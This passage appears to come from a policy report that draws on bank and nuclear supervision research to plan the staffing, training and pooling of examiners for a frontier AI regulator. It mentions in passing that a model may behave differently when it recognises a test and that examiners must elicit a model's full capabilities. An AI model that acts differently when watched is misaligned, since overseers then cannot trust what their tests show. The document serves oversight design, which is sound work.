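In the early 1980s twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mostly made home loans. One covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas from an office in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texans had campaigned since the 1950s to move the office to Dallas, but Arkansas's delegation in Congress had blocked them. By 1983 the delegation had lost much of its influence. The board in Washington approved the move, mainly because Dallas had a better airport, and the office relocated that September.

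Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Almost all of the 11 who stayed on were clerks or junior assistants. Only two field supervisors remained to split almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Later in the decade, during the savings and loan crisis, the normal maximum was considered to be three thrifts per supervisor.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares federally chartered thrifts in this district with those in the rest of the country, before and after the move. All of them were subject to the same rules, so only the closeness of supervision should have changed in this district alone.

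Thrifts in the district moved into riskier property lending. The share of their assets in these loans rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at thrifts elsewhere, and the difference was over 7 points by the end of 1985. They also grew 15% to 21% faster. Texas had an oil-driven property boom in those years that could also explain this, so Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, where oil mattered just as little. The Arkansas thrifts still took more risk. Commercial banks in the district, which had other supervisors, did not take more risk.

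The thrifts slightly improved their reported capital ratios with accounting devices, such as counting goodwill and deferred losses towards capital, while their more solid capital fell by about 1% of assets. Anyone who relied on the reported ratios would have concluded that the thrifts were getting safer. Laws such as New York's RAISE Act could have the same serious problem, because they depend on what AI developers report about themselves.

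The lack of supervisors also let hopeless thrifts stay open longer. Those that failed were about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to have been short of required capital a year before they failed. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate, in a calculation they admit is naive, that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion, or almost $150 million for each person who had resigned.

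Rebuilding the staff took years, partly because the Reagan administration was cutting federal jobs. At the start of 1986, the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. The number of examinations more than tripled from 1985, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. The build-up of risky loans stopped when the borrowed staff arrived.

This is probably the best evidence in the section that examiners matter, as distinct from rules. It is weaker evidence on how many agencies to have. The district office was the only body supervising these thrifts for the federal insurance fund, so when its staff left, no other federal agency could take over. But the rescue was possible because eleven sister offices employed people who knew the same rules and methods. A country would have nowhere to borrow 250 examiners from if it had a single AI agency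 in a single building, or ten agencies that all tested models differently.

The thrift system also separated examining from deciding, much as some AI proposals would. Examiners worked for Washington and checked the books for technical violations. They could not question the value of a thrift's loans or ask it to correct anything. Supervisors worked for the regional banks, read the examiners' reports and dealt with the thrifts. The two groups communicated poorly and were sometimes hostile to each other. Most examiners kept their jobs after the move, but examinations fell by 28% and many visits shrank to part of a day.

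Both groups were therefore weaker at once, so the study can't separate their effects. Still, a full team of examiners probably couldn't have prevented the damage when only two people were available to act on their reports. A central body that examined Tern's developer on behalf of the banking, hospital and energy regulators would have the same weakness if each regulator kept just one person to read its findings. It would also need permission to make judgements, which the thrift examiners lacked. They could confirm that a form was complete, but not say that the loan behind it was terrible.

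### More hours for the same kind of bank

Supervision rarely disappears as it did in Dallas. Agencies more often have to decide whether a firm that already gets 1,000 hours of supervision should get 1,200.

The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, through twelve districts whose boundaries still reflect the banking centres of 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A company with $25 billion would therefore be among the largest in St. Louis but not in New York. If each district's managers concentrate on their largest firms, two very similar companies will get different amounts of attention because they are in different districts.

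Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, checked this with supervisors' time sheets from 2006 to 2014. In the paper's 2019 revision, the five largest companies in each district, plus any nearly as large as the fifth, got more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. An earlier estimate on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), was only 15% to 50% more, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the method.

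Hirtle and colleagues matched each of the top companies, those among the largest in their district, with a similar company that was not among the largest in its own. The top companies had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans relative to their lending, steadier earnings, and less trouble in downturns. The two groups were about equally profitable and grew at about the same rate. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility.

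That is a good result for a modest amount of extra work, if the extra hours caused it. Hirtle and her co-authors can't rule out that being a region's leading bank brings other advantages, such as loyal customers. They also know how many hours supervisors worked, but not what the supervisors did or how well they did it. The comparison leaves out the biggest Wall Street companies, because no other district has a similar company. Frontier AI developers are more like those companies than like a large bank in Missouri.

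The time sheets offer some evidence on economies of scale, but only in the size of the firm being examined. Size, complexity and type explain nearly half of the variation in hours between companies. Hirtle and her co-authors assume that each extra dollar of assets adds less to the need for supervision than the one before, and say their estimates are consistent with a theoretical model by the economists Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend. So a firm twice as large would probably need less than twice the examining. But a government designing AI oversight needs to know whether one agency with 60 examiners would do more than three agencies with 20 each, and the time sheets don't show that.

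A company's size rank in its district affected how much attention examiners gave it, apart from how risky it looked. A single national AI agency might neglect a small developer for this reason, much as the FSA neglected Northern Rock. A second agency with a smaller territory would probably look at that developer more closely if it were the largest company there. A single agency could get the same result by giving every developer a minimum number of examination hours.

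### Examiners who moved further away

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, works through local field offices. Between 1985 and 2015 it opened some and closed others. It tended to close a small office and combine it with a larger one nearby when the larger one was losing business. A bank's examiners could therefore end up in a more distant town because of what was happening to other banks.

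Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, followed the banks after these closures. Their capital ratios fell by a little over 2% compared with those of similar banks, which would take a bank from 10% to about 9.8%. The drop was small, but the banks made it deliberately by paying larger dividends. It appeared about a year after the closure and lasted for more than four years. Failures also became more common two or three years after the closure. Banks did the reverse when an office opened. State-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC does not supervise, showed no effect.

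This is more surprising than the Dallas result because the OCC was still supervising these banks. Its headquarters received the same quarterly reports, and examiners still visited, only from further away. The effect also remained steady over the period, even though computers and communications improved enormously. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage similarly found, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, that banks took more risk after a regulator's office closed and suffered larger loan losses in the 2008–09 crisis. Nearby supervisors made banks recognise losses sooner, limited large payouts and gave them useful advice.

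This appears to contradict the study of state and federal examiners, in which the local examiners were more lenient. The likely explanation is that working near a bank doesn't make an examiner loyal to the local area. OCC field examiners and state examiners both work near the banks they examine, but the OCC is a national agency and, unlike a state, has little reason to care about one town's unemployment rate. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, though it fits the research on European banks, where central supervisors are stricter and local ones know more.

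If it is right, AI examiners would ideally spend much of their time at the developers, and their pay and promotion would depend on someone with no stake in the developers' success. Either a single national agency or a central examining body that worked for several regulators could provide this. A state office might find it harder if the developer was one of the state's largest taxpayers.

Distance may still matter when examining an AI company, even though examiners can test Tern from another continent and have no loan officers to visit. People probably dismissed distance in a similar way for banks once the quarterly reports became electronic. Remote tests would show how the model behaves, but it's easier to find out in person whether anyone listened to the safety team's objections last spring.

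### A lenient supervisor and its replacements

After the savings and loan crisis, the federal government abolished the board that had approved the move to Dallas and replaced it in 1989 with the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Banks soon had reasons to prefer the OTS to other regulators. Agarwal and his co-authors recount that the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it in 2007, after the OCC had looked harder at Countrywide's property appraisals and the Federal Reserve had criticised one of its riskier types of loan.

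The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets when it collapsed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. The FDIC shared responsibility as the bank's insurer. A congressional investigation put much of the blame on the two agencies' inconsistent oversight, which had delayed corrective action.

In 2011 the OTS closed and its work passed to the OCC and the FDIC. Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, used the change to study what happens when the same firms get a stricter supervisor. They found that the former OTS banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10% on average, contrary to the usual fear that strictness reduces lending. The increase was concentrated among banks with plenty of capital and among those that had changed how they were managed after the new supervisors arrived.

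This episode shows that a government can remove a lenient regulator without obvious harm to the industry, and supporters of a single AI regulator could cite it as evidence that closing a weak agency helps. But the thrifts moved to two agencies, both of which already existed and were tougher. Merging a strict agency into a lenient one might weaken supervision. The episode is more useful as a warning about letting companies choose who examines them, as developers presumably could when they hired a verifier under the FRONTIER Act.

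### Numbers and skill

These studies measure examiners' time and presence much better than their ability. The nearest thing to evidence on ability is Agarwal and colleagues' finding that state agencies short of money and qualified people graded banks more leniently. But Kandrac and Schlusche read the same research as finding no link between leniency and the number of examiners, whereas the number mattered greatly in their own study.

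The two findings can be reconciled, since going from two supervisors to 250 is different from going from 40 to 50. Once an agency has enough people to visit every firm, their knowledge may well matter more than their number. An AI agency with five companies to examine would soon have enough people to visit them all, after which skill would be the constraint.

Experienced supervisors were hard to replace even in the thrift industry. Before the move to Dallas, the president of the Little Rock bank warned Washington that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market". In the 1984 financial year, the district's share of trainee examiners was about twice the national figure. If regulators could not find experienced supervisors within two years for a business as well understood as mortgage lending, a new AI agency should not expect to find them in the 180 days that the FRONTIER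 Act allows for writing its regulations.

This evidence supports training examiners before an agency needs them, and in more than one place. It doesn't show which kind of training works. To learn that, researchers would have to compare examiners with different preparation at the same kind of firm, but the bank studies compare agencies, hours and offices.

### Rotation and the revolving door

Wills's defences against capture include rotating supervisors between companies and keeping them away from the companies' offices. The evidence from banks is quite different for each.

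Banks took more risk when their examiners moved away, and whatever independence the agency gained did not make up for it. Gopalan and his co-authors warn that an agency that distances its supervisors from banks to prevent capture may end up with riskier banks.

Rotation looks safer because the 250 people who came to the Dallas district in 1986 knew nothing about the thrifts they were examining, and the risk-taking stopped anyway. Kandrac and Schlusche suspect that they would have achieved even more if they had known the firms. The comparison also rather favors newcomers, because they were filling an almost empty office. It shows that trained newcomers are much better than no examiners, not that they are better than trained examiners in their fourth year at the same firm.

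The field office closures also give no reason to think that familiarity with examiners was the main thing the banks lost. Gopalan and colleagues found that the banks that had been with a closed office the longest reacted less to losing it. If long relationships were what kept banks careful, those banks should have changed the most. Perhaps their old examiners had become lenient, so losing them made little difference, or perhaps the banks had formed lasting good habits.

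An AI agency could reasonably rotate its examiners between developers while keeping them physically close to the one they were examining. Rotation would be easier for an agency that covered all the developers, since its staff could move without changing employers. If each regulator had only two people who understood frontier models, it would have too few to rotate.

The revolving door, in which officials leave to work for the firms they used to examine, is harder to judge. In 2013 Agarwal and his co-authors found no support for it as a reason for the states' leniency. But in their 2012 draft they had written that capture by the industry, along with the characteristics of supervisory staff, could explain some of the differences between states. The conclusion evidently depended on how they did the analysis, so it would be unwise to rely on either version.

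Their method also compares states to find out why some were softer than others, so it would show nothing if examiners everywhere hoped equally for a job at a bank and all went a little easier as a result. The temptation may not be comparable either, since a state bank examiner might double her salary by joining a local bank, but an AI developer could offer an examiner many times her current pay. Waiting periods before such moves are probably sensible, but the case for them rests more on common sense than on these studies.

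### Five developers and no failures to count

All of this research depends on conditions that banking has and frontier AI mostly lacks. Banks file quarterly reports in a standard form, and examiners from different agencies grade banks on the same scale. There are thousands of banks, and when one fails, the FDIC records the date and the cost. Economists could therefore find out years later which examiners had been too lenient.

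Suppose two agencies graded Tern's developer differently, with one finding its safeguards adequate and the other wanting to stop the release. If the model goes on sale and nothing terrible happens, the lenient agency may have been right or may have been lucky. It would be hard to tell which, because a developer's near misses are much easier to hide than a bank's closure. If something terrible did happen, it would provide evidence, but only through harm that nobody would choose to accept.

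Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a failure, there would be too few AI developers to measure how examiners affect the failure rate. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervisors raised a thrift's chance of failing by about 5 percentage points over several years. That adds up to a couple of dozen extra failures among several hundred thrifts, but the same effect among five AI developers would be a quarter of one failure, which no statistical method could detect, however good the records were.

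The banks that lost a field office began failing two or three years later. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, each with a different safety team and different tests. By the time the effects of a lenient examination became visible, both the model and the method of examining it would probably be obsolete.

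## How examiners are trained and how many an AI agency would need

The bank studies count examiners' hours and visits but provide little evidence about what makes an examiner good. Agencies have had to judge this in practice when deciding whether a trainee is ready to question a bank's directors or inspect a reactor alone. Banking and nuclear power are the most useful examples because regulators in both assign people to one company or plant for long periods, as an AI supervisor probably would.

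### How a bank examiner earns a commission

New examiners at the Federal Reserve begin as assistants and work towards a commission, the qualification that makes someone a full examiner. According to its *Welcome Message* for examiner training, the Federal Reserve has separate commissioning programmes for large financial institutions, community banks and consumer compliance.

In an older version of the programme, which shows the stages more clearly, assistants specialised in the soundness of banks, consumer affairs or information technology. According to the Federal Reserve's *Examiner Education Course Catalog*, they took three levels of courses, passed two proficiency exams and had to satisfy their managers that they could do the job. They also learned to write reports and run meetings with a bank's managers. They then took a compulsory course on bank management. The Federal Reserve's *Course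 Description for Bank Management (BankMan)* (2009) describes the course as suited to people with two to three years' relevant experience, so few assistants can have earned a commission much faster than that.

In the last stage, trainees practiced running an examination. The Federal Reserve's *Course Description for Examination Management (XMan)* (2009) outlines a final course built around a single case. In the FDIC's similar three-week course, *Examination Management School*, each trainee played the examiner-in-charge, who leads the team, from the first preparations to the finished report.

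Trainee bank examiners learn mostly at real banks. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Federal Reserve's Approach to Examination Staff Training* explains that trainees need to see many institutions, simple and complex, to develop the judgement the work requires. Trainees in AI would have only five or six developers to learn from, and could visit them all without seeing a badly run one, or without seeing a well-run one. Their training would therefore have to rely more on invented cases like the FDIC's.

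### How a resident inspector qualifies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at American power plants and relies much less on courses to train them. The NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) gives inspectors 24 months to qualify. Resident inspectors go through three phases, which the *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) sets out task by task.

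In the Fundamental phase, trainees prepare to work at a plant by completing radiation and site-access training and practising recording an allegation about a safety problem. In the Basic phase, they visit plants and learn routine duties under direct supervision. A manager then watches them work on site and decides whether they are ready for a posting. In the Apprentice phase, they handle daily inspections on their own while the senior resident inspector teaches them the harder parts.

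For each task, a mentor observes the trainee and records either "met standards" or "not ready yet", with reasons. A board of at least three people conducts the final assessment. Candidates receive practical problems 30 to 45 days ahead, work out how to resolve them, and discuss their answers with the board, usually for two to three hours in total. The chair cannot be the candidate's supervisor, and members assess the candidate separately before comparing their assessments. Candidates who do not pass practise their weak points and try again.

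An AI agency could copy much of this. It could give a trainee a file on an imaginary developer, with test results, board minutes and a complaint from an engineer, and a month to decide what to ask and whom to interview. Finding mentors would be harder, because the NRC wants them to be highly skilled inspectors with time away from their normal duties, and a new agency would have no such people. The NRC also drew up its list of tasks by asking experienced and recently qualified inspectors what the job involved. Nobody has examined frontier developers with full legal powers for long enough to describe that job with the same confidence.

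AI examiners' training would also go out of date faster than nuclear inspectors' training. When an operations inspector moves to a plant with a different type of reactor, the NRC allows up to two years to finish the training for it. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in two years.

### Generalists who lead and specialists who join

Technical expertise is only one of the four areas in which the NRC trains inspectors, according to its *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023). The others are the law, regulatory practice and dealing with people. Inspectors still specialise, with 17 classifications that include cybersecurity inspector, fire protection inspector and safety culture assessor. Technical experts who have never qualified as inspectors may help with an inspection only under the guidance of a qualified inspector.

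Large banks get a similar mixture. A team under a lead supervisor concentrates on each bank. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the New York Fed added risk specialists to these teams after the 2008 financial crisis. The committee that coordinates supervision of the very largest firms also includes people from the Federal Reserve's research, markets and payments staff.

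This arrangement would suit AI because it makes good use of people who are hard to recruit. A biologist from a national laboratory could help test whether Tern gives dangerous advice about a virus without first spending two years learning to be an examiner. The qualified examiner would know which records the developer must hand over and how to write a finding that the developer has to answer. The biologist could then return to her laboratory or help examine another developer.

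Relying on an examination's leader to call in specialists fails if the leader knows too little to realise that one is needed. A leader who has never tested a model may not notice that the developer's biology test consisted entirely of textbook questions, and so may never call a biologist. Leaders in AI would probably need more technical knowledge than leaders in banking, where much of what an examiner checks has been standard for decades.

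### What examining a frontier developer takes

The most distinctive skill is drawing out everything a model can do, which AI researchers call elicitation. Suppose a developer gives its model, Tern, 100 computer break-in tasks and it completes 12. With a tool for running code it completes 31, and with ten attempts at each task it completes 54. All three figures are correct, but a patient attacker would care about the last one. An examiner has to judge whether the developer's testers stopped too early, and may have to continue the testing.

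To judge whether a test is valid, an examiner must ask whether its result supports the developer's claim. It may not if the model saw the questions in training or behaves differently when it recognises a test. Even experienced examiners can find such questions difficult. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2023) reports that the Federal Reserve's examination of how Silicon Valley Bank managed its financial models in the summer of 2022 produced no findings. By November, examiners had concluded that the bank's simulations of rising interest rates were unreliable. The earlier examination may not have covered those simulations. The bank failed the following March, partly because of rising rates.

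Examiners would also have to read safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that Tern cannot provide the knowledge needed to build a weapon, or that it could but its safeguards prevent it. Each argument needs different evidence, and the examiner has to find any step that the evidence doesn't support.

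The table adds the remaining skills. Its last column is a rough judgement about regulators in general, and individual agencies will differ.

| Skill | What the examiner does | Do sector regulators have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out capabilities | Improves instructions and tools until the model's results stop improving | Rarely; mostly developers and specialist testers |
| Judging test validity | Checks whether a result supports the claim | Partly; bank examiners review financial models and medicines regulators review trials |
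| Cyber expertise | Judges whether the model would really help an attacker | Partly; many know defence better than attack |
| Biological expertise | Judges whether advice would work in a laboratory | In some health agencies; knowledge of weapons is mostly in defence and national laboratories |
| Information security | Checks who could steal or alter the model's weights | Yes, in banking and nuclear power |
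| Reading safety cases | Looks for gaps between argument and evidence | Partly; nuclear regulators study the probability of accidents |
| Auditing governance | Finds out who can stop a release, and whether anyone has | Yes, especially in banking |

Sector regulators already employ people who can do part of this work. Bank examiners spend much of their time checking whether directors receive bad news and act on it, and could do the same at Tern's developer with fairly little preparation. An AI agency could borrow such staff and save its most competitive salaries for people who can test models.

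The borrowing could also go the other way. A hospital regulator with one staff member who had spent a year on a frontier examination would be much better at judging whether a central team's findings applied to its hospitals.

### Pay and recruitment

Agencies can train beginners or hire people who already know the industry, and some do both. In 2009 the Farm Credit Administration, which oversees lenders to American farmers, hired beginners as examiners. For some posts it wanted people with five to 15 years in banking, financial services or regulation, and it often hired specialists in fields such as accounting and credit. An AI agency could find accountants and security experts with 15 years' experience, but no one with that much experience testing frontier models.

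People who can test them can usually work for a developer instead. Some will accept lower pay to serve the public, as Wills hopes, but the agency could also pay more. If it employed 120 people at an average cost of $500,000 each, it would cost $60 million a year, or $10 million for each of six developers. Tern's developer, which in the earlier example had spent $12 billion on AI over three years, would pay about a quarter of 1% of its annual AI spending.

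The agency could pay high salaries if Congress let it charge developers and exempted it from normal government pay scales. Hospital inspectors and bank examiners doing comparable work would resent those salaries, which still might not match what a developer offers in shares. But the agency needs perhaps a few dozen people with rare skills who are willing to stay for several years, so it doesn't have to outbid developers for everyone.

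Recruiting from developers creates conflicts of interest. According to the Federal Reserve's *Examiner Credentials, Commissions, and Conflicts of Interest*, examiners need a credential from the Board and may not take part in examining an institution if they have a relationship that creates the appearance of a conflict. Under the same rule, an AI agency could not let a former employee who still held a developer's shares examine that developer. It could require new staff to sell their shares, where the shares can be sold, or assign those staff to other companies. With only six developers, each restriction would make the team much harder to organise.

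### How many people for six developers

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of its eight largest firms. Teams of the same size for six frontier AI developers would need 90 to 120 people. This is an illustration, since nobody has shown that an AI developer needs as much attention as a giant bank.

An AI developer might need fewer examiners than a global bank because it has far fewer products. But in the strategy Eisenbach and colleagues describe, the bank remains responsible for identifying and managing its own risks, while supervisors check that it has strong processes for doing so and make their own assessment of its capital and cash. AI has no equivalent of the capital ratio, so examiners would need more people to do more of the testing themselves, or at least to repeat some of the developer's tests.

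The 90 to 120 also excludes specialists who would move between developers. For example, if each developer needs a biologist for only two months a year, one biologist could cover all six. Adding 30 specialists, which is another invented number, would bring the total to between 120 and 150.

One examining body would need fewer examiners than several. If the banking, health and energy regulators each built a full team for all six developers, they would need between 270 and 360 examiners, not counting shared specialists. If one body did the examining and each regulator kept five people to interpret its findings, the three regulators would need only 15 people in addition to the central body's staff. The number of examiners would be much the same whether the central body belonged to a single AI regulator or served several agencies.

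### The trainees behind every hundred examiners

An agency that wants 100 qualified examiners has to employ more than 100 people, because some leave each year and their replacements take time to train. If 15% leave each year, 15 trainees must qualify annually to replace them. If trainees leave at the same rate and training takes two years, the agency has to hire about 20.8 people a year, of whom 17.6 remain after one year and 15 after two. It therefore has about 38 trainees at the start of each year, in addition to its 100 examiners.

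More generally, for *Q* qualified examiners, a share *a* of staff leaving each year and *T* years of training,

trainees = *Q* × [1/(1 − *a*)^*T* − 1].

All the rates in the table, including the 15%, are assumptions. The two-year column uses a period close to the NRC's limit and to the minimum that the older Federal Reserve courses suggest.

| Share leaving each year | Trainees if training takes one year | Two years | Four years |
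|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 23 | 52 |
| 15% | 18 | 38 | 92 |
| 25% | 33 | 78 | 216 |

If training takes four years and 15% of staff leave each year, the agency needs almost as many trainees as trained examiners. If 25% leave each year, it needs more than twice as many trainees as trained examiners. Halving the length of training or keeping people longer can therefore matter as much as a large recruitment campaign. Giving credit for what people already know would also help. The NRC lets managers accept earlier experience in place of parts of its training programme, and a division director can ask for an exam to confirm that knowledge.

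Trainees also take up examiners' time. If each needs a fifth of a mentor's working week, 38 trainees occupy nearly eight full-time examiners and 92 occupy about 18. The net loss of examiners' time is a little smaller, because trainees do some useful work.

The formula gives the same total whether 100 examiners work in one agency or in several, but small agencies are much more exposed to bad luck. If each examiner independently has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, an agency with 100 will nearly always lose between 8 and 22, and can hire trainees in advance. A hospital regulator with three has a 39% chance of losing at least one. Each departure takes away a third of its expertise, and it probably has no trainee ready. Departures may not be independent either, because a new AI laboratory could make offers to a dozen examiners in the same month.

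A new agency would start with no examiners, which is a harder problem than replacing those who leave. It could pair bank or nuclear examiners, who know how to inspect a company, with people from an AI institute, who know how to test a model. Neither group would be fully qualified at first, but each could teach the other. The agency could also begin by examining one or two developers instead of all six.

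### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows what happens when a company grows faster than the team that supervises it. The bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from about $50 billion in assets at the end of 2017 to more than $200 billion four years later. After it announced a large loss on its investments, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day and asked for another $100 billion the next morning.

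The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that the Federal Reserve's total supervisory staff fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. Until 2021, about three examiners worked permanently on the bank, and others joined for particular examinations. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General counted 7,919 hours of supervision of the bank in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, a year when the bank's assets passed $100 billion. The pandemic explains part of the fall in hours, as the Federal Reserve cancelled five planned examinations of the bank during it.

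Many of the examiners also usually worked on smaller banks, and they tended to judge the managers by the bank's healthy profits. They noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed risk but probably underestimated how serious these were for a bank of its size. Interviewees told the inspector general that the Federal Reserve had given these examiners no extra training when it raised the size limit for the banks they covered from $50 billion to $100 billion.

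When Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion in assets, it became subject to stricter rules and a new supervisory team, but there was no plan for the handover. In March 2021 the San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more people, to make a team of 20. The Federal Reserve Board approved six in May and six in June, and the team's leader started recruiting that summer. According to the inspector general, the team was fully staffed in August 2022, more than a year after the handover, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that it had only 15 full-time members that December.

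The new team soon saw that the bank was in worse shape than its grades suggested. In autumn 2021 the team considered lowering the grades, but the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and the new team decided it needed more evidence. The lower grades came out in August 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the old rating had made the new team start by assuming that the bank was well managed.

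Both teams worked for the San Francisco Fed, so a single agency can still have a bad handover. The same could happen in a single AI agency with one division for large developers and another for small ones. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds would create a similar jump in oversight, since only developers that count as very large have to hire an outside verifier. An agency could start building the larger team well before a developer reaches a threshold. One official suggested bringing in more experienced examiners when a growing bank reached $75 billion, three-quarters of the way to the $100 billion threshold for banks.

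The Federal Reserve suggested an entrance examination for fast-growing firms, a clear plan for moving those firms between supervisory teams, and more training and rotation for supervisors. An entrance examination seems especially useful for AI, because the new team would form its own view of the developer at the start and would have less reason to defend the previous team's.

More supervisors alone would probably not have saved the bank. In 2022 supervisors spent 24,719 hours on it, more than three times as many as in 2019. At 1,750 hours a year each, that is about 14 full-time people, nearly as many as one of the eight giant banks had in 2014. So 15 to 20 people per AI developer may be too few. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and supervisors were still drafting an informal agreement on fixing its management. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they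 had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting.

The Federal Reserve's own checks also failed to reveal the weakness. Every year from 2018 to 2022, officials in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision "Strong" or "Effective". Some of these officials both helped supervise large banks and graded the supervisors. According to the review, this dual role may lead local staff to defer to them. An AI agency's reviewers should not take part in examinations they will later judge.

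### Tools that save examiners' time

AI tools could reduce the number of examiners an agency needs. They could run thousands of tests overnight, search a developer's records for mentions of a cancelled safety check, and draft parts of a report. As an invented example, suppose 120 examiners spend half their time on such work and tools halve that time. The agency would save the work of 30 people, or 20 if ten people had to check the tools. It might reasonably spend the time on more thorough examinations instead of cutting staff.

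An older and simpler tool guided the examiners of Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve used a statistical model called BETR (Bank Exams Tailored to Risk) to recommend how many hours of examination each bank needed. For Silicon Valley Bank it recommended 4,870 hours in 2019 and 3,920 in 2020. In each year, only 50 of those hours were for liquidity, the bank's ability to pay customers who want their money back, and the bank later failed because it could not pay them.

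The Federal Reserve had designed BETR for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. An official told the inspector general that nobody had tested it on larger regional banks, because there were too few of them. Examiners spent more hours than the model recommended. The guidance allowed them to overrule it, but some believed they had to accept its results. One called the recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff". The Federal Reserve later agreed to consider dropping the model for some or all regional banks.

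People can also ignore a tool that works. In June 2022 a separate monitoring team using an early-warning model put the bank's parent company on a watch list and warned about its losses from rising interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, the bank's supervisors did not shift their attention to those losses. A better tool would have helped little unless somebody had a duty to respond to its warnings.

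An agency overseeing only six AI developers could never collect enough failures to test a model that decides which developer needs the most attention, so people should probably make that decision and give their reasons. Tools for narrower jobs are easier to check. Staff could hide 60 known faults in a set of records and see how many the tool finds. If it finds all 60, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults of that kind, but they would learn nothing about how well it finds other kinds.

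The best tool for reading Tern's records may be Tern itself or a model from one of its competitors. A tool built on Tern might share its blind spots, and a competitor's model would give another company access to secret findings unless the agency ran the model on its own computers. Using models from two developers and having people recheck a sample of the results would reduce the risk of a shared mistake but would save less time.

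Tools could also make it harder to train the next examiners. Trainees at the NRC learn by doing routine inspections under supervision before they handle anything difficult. If software reads the logs and writes the first drafts, an AI agency will need fewer beginners, but it will also have fewer simple tasks for them to learn from. It may have to let trainees do some examinations by hand, even when a tool would be faster, so that in five years it still has examiners who can recognize the tool's mistakes.

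## Examinations that several agencies already share

Agencies that can't each hire enough examiners can pool the ones they have. American bank regulators have done this since the 1970s, and a European law that took effect in January 2025 set up joint teams to examine technology suppliers. Both arrangements are within finance, where the agencies already knew one another and used similar methods. Bank, medical and energy regulators would start with much less in common.

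### A council that writes the forms

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) opened in March 1979 under a 1978 federal law. Its six voting members represent the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the CFPB, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), and state regulators. The state regulators gained their vote only in 2006, according to GPO's *Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC)*.

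The council can prescribe standards and report forms for the federal agencies' examinations, but otherwise it can only make recommendations. It has a small staff and cannot order a bank to do anything. It also runs schools for its members' examiners, and state employees can attend them, as NCUA's *FFIEC Members Adopt Policy Statement* describes.

This role is modest but useful, because an FDIC examiner knows where to find things in an OCC report. But it doesn't make examiners agree. State and federal examiners used the same five-point scale for years, and the federal ones were still much stricter. A council for AI could standardise how agencies record a test of Tern, but the agencies might still disagree about whether the result was good enough.

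### One examination of a supplier to many banks

Small banks usually rent the software that runs their accounts and payments, and a few large companies supply much of it. If one of these companies fails, hundreds of banks may be unable to serve their customers. Bank regulators can therefore examine the suppliers as well as the banks. These supplier examinations are the closest existing match to examining a frontier AI developer.

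When a supplier's customers have different regulators, those regulators normally examine it together. They do this to use fewer examiners and to reduce the number of visits the supplier has to deal with, according to FFIEC's *Supervisory Policy*. The Federal Regulatory Agencies' *Administrative Guidelines* (2012) set out the procedure.

The agencies first have to find the suppliers. A bank must tell its regulator about a supplier within 30 days of signing a contract or starting to use the service, whichever comes first. If a regulator discovers a supplier that the agencies don't yet examine, it invites the others to a "discovery review", a visit to learn what the company does and how much its customers depend on it. The agencies' lawyers may also have to decide whether the law covers the company. Regional officials then meet to agree which smaller suppliers to examine and who can spare the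 staff. The agencies choose the largest suppliers together at national level.

One agency leads, usually for two examination cycles, and then hands over to another. For the largest suppliers, the agencies plan this rotation seven years ahead. The incoming lead examiner should join the last activities before the handover, and the outgoing agency must pass on all its working papers. The two teams that examined Silicon Valley Bank worked for the same agency but had no such plan.

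The lead examiner drafts the findings, gets the other agencies' examiners to agree, and signs the report together with a supervisory office of the lead agency. The draft is due within 45 days of the final meeting with the supplier's managers, and the office has another 15 days to approve it. Suppliers get a rating from 1 to 5, as banks do. A rating of 3 or worse may lead to enforcement, so all the participating agencies must agree to it. If the examiners can't agree, the dispute goes up each agency's chain of command.

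The supplier's board receives the rating in a letter. The agencies send an open section of the report, with the main findings but no rating, to the supplier and its client banks. Only the agencies see the confidential section. Client banks automatically receive reports on suppliers rated 4 or 5 but generally have to ask for the others. A bank that is still choosing a supplier can't see the report, because the agencies' authority depends on an existing contract.

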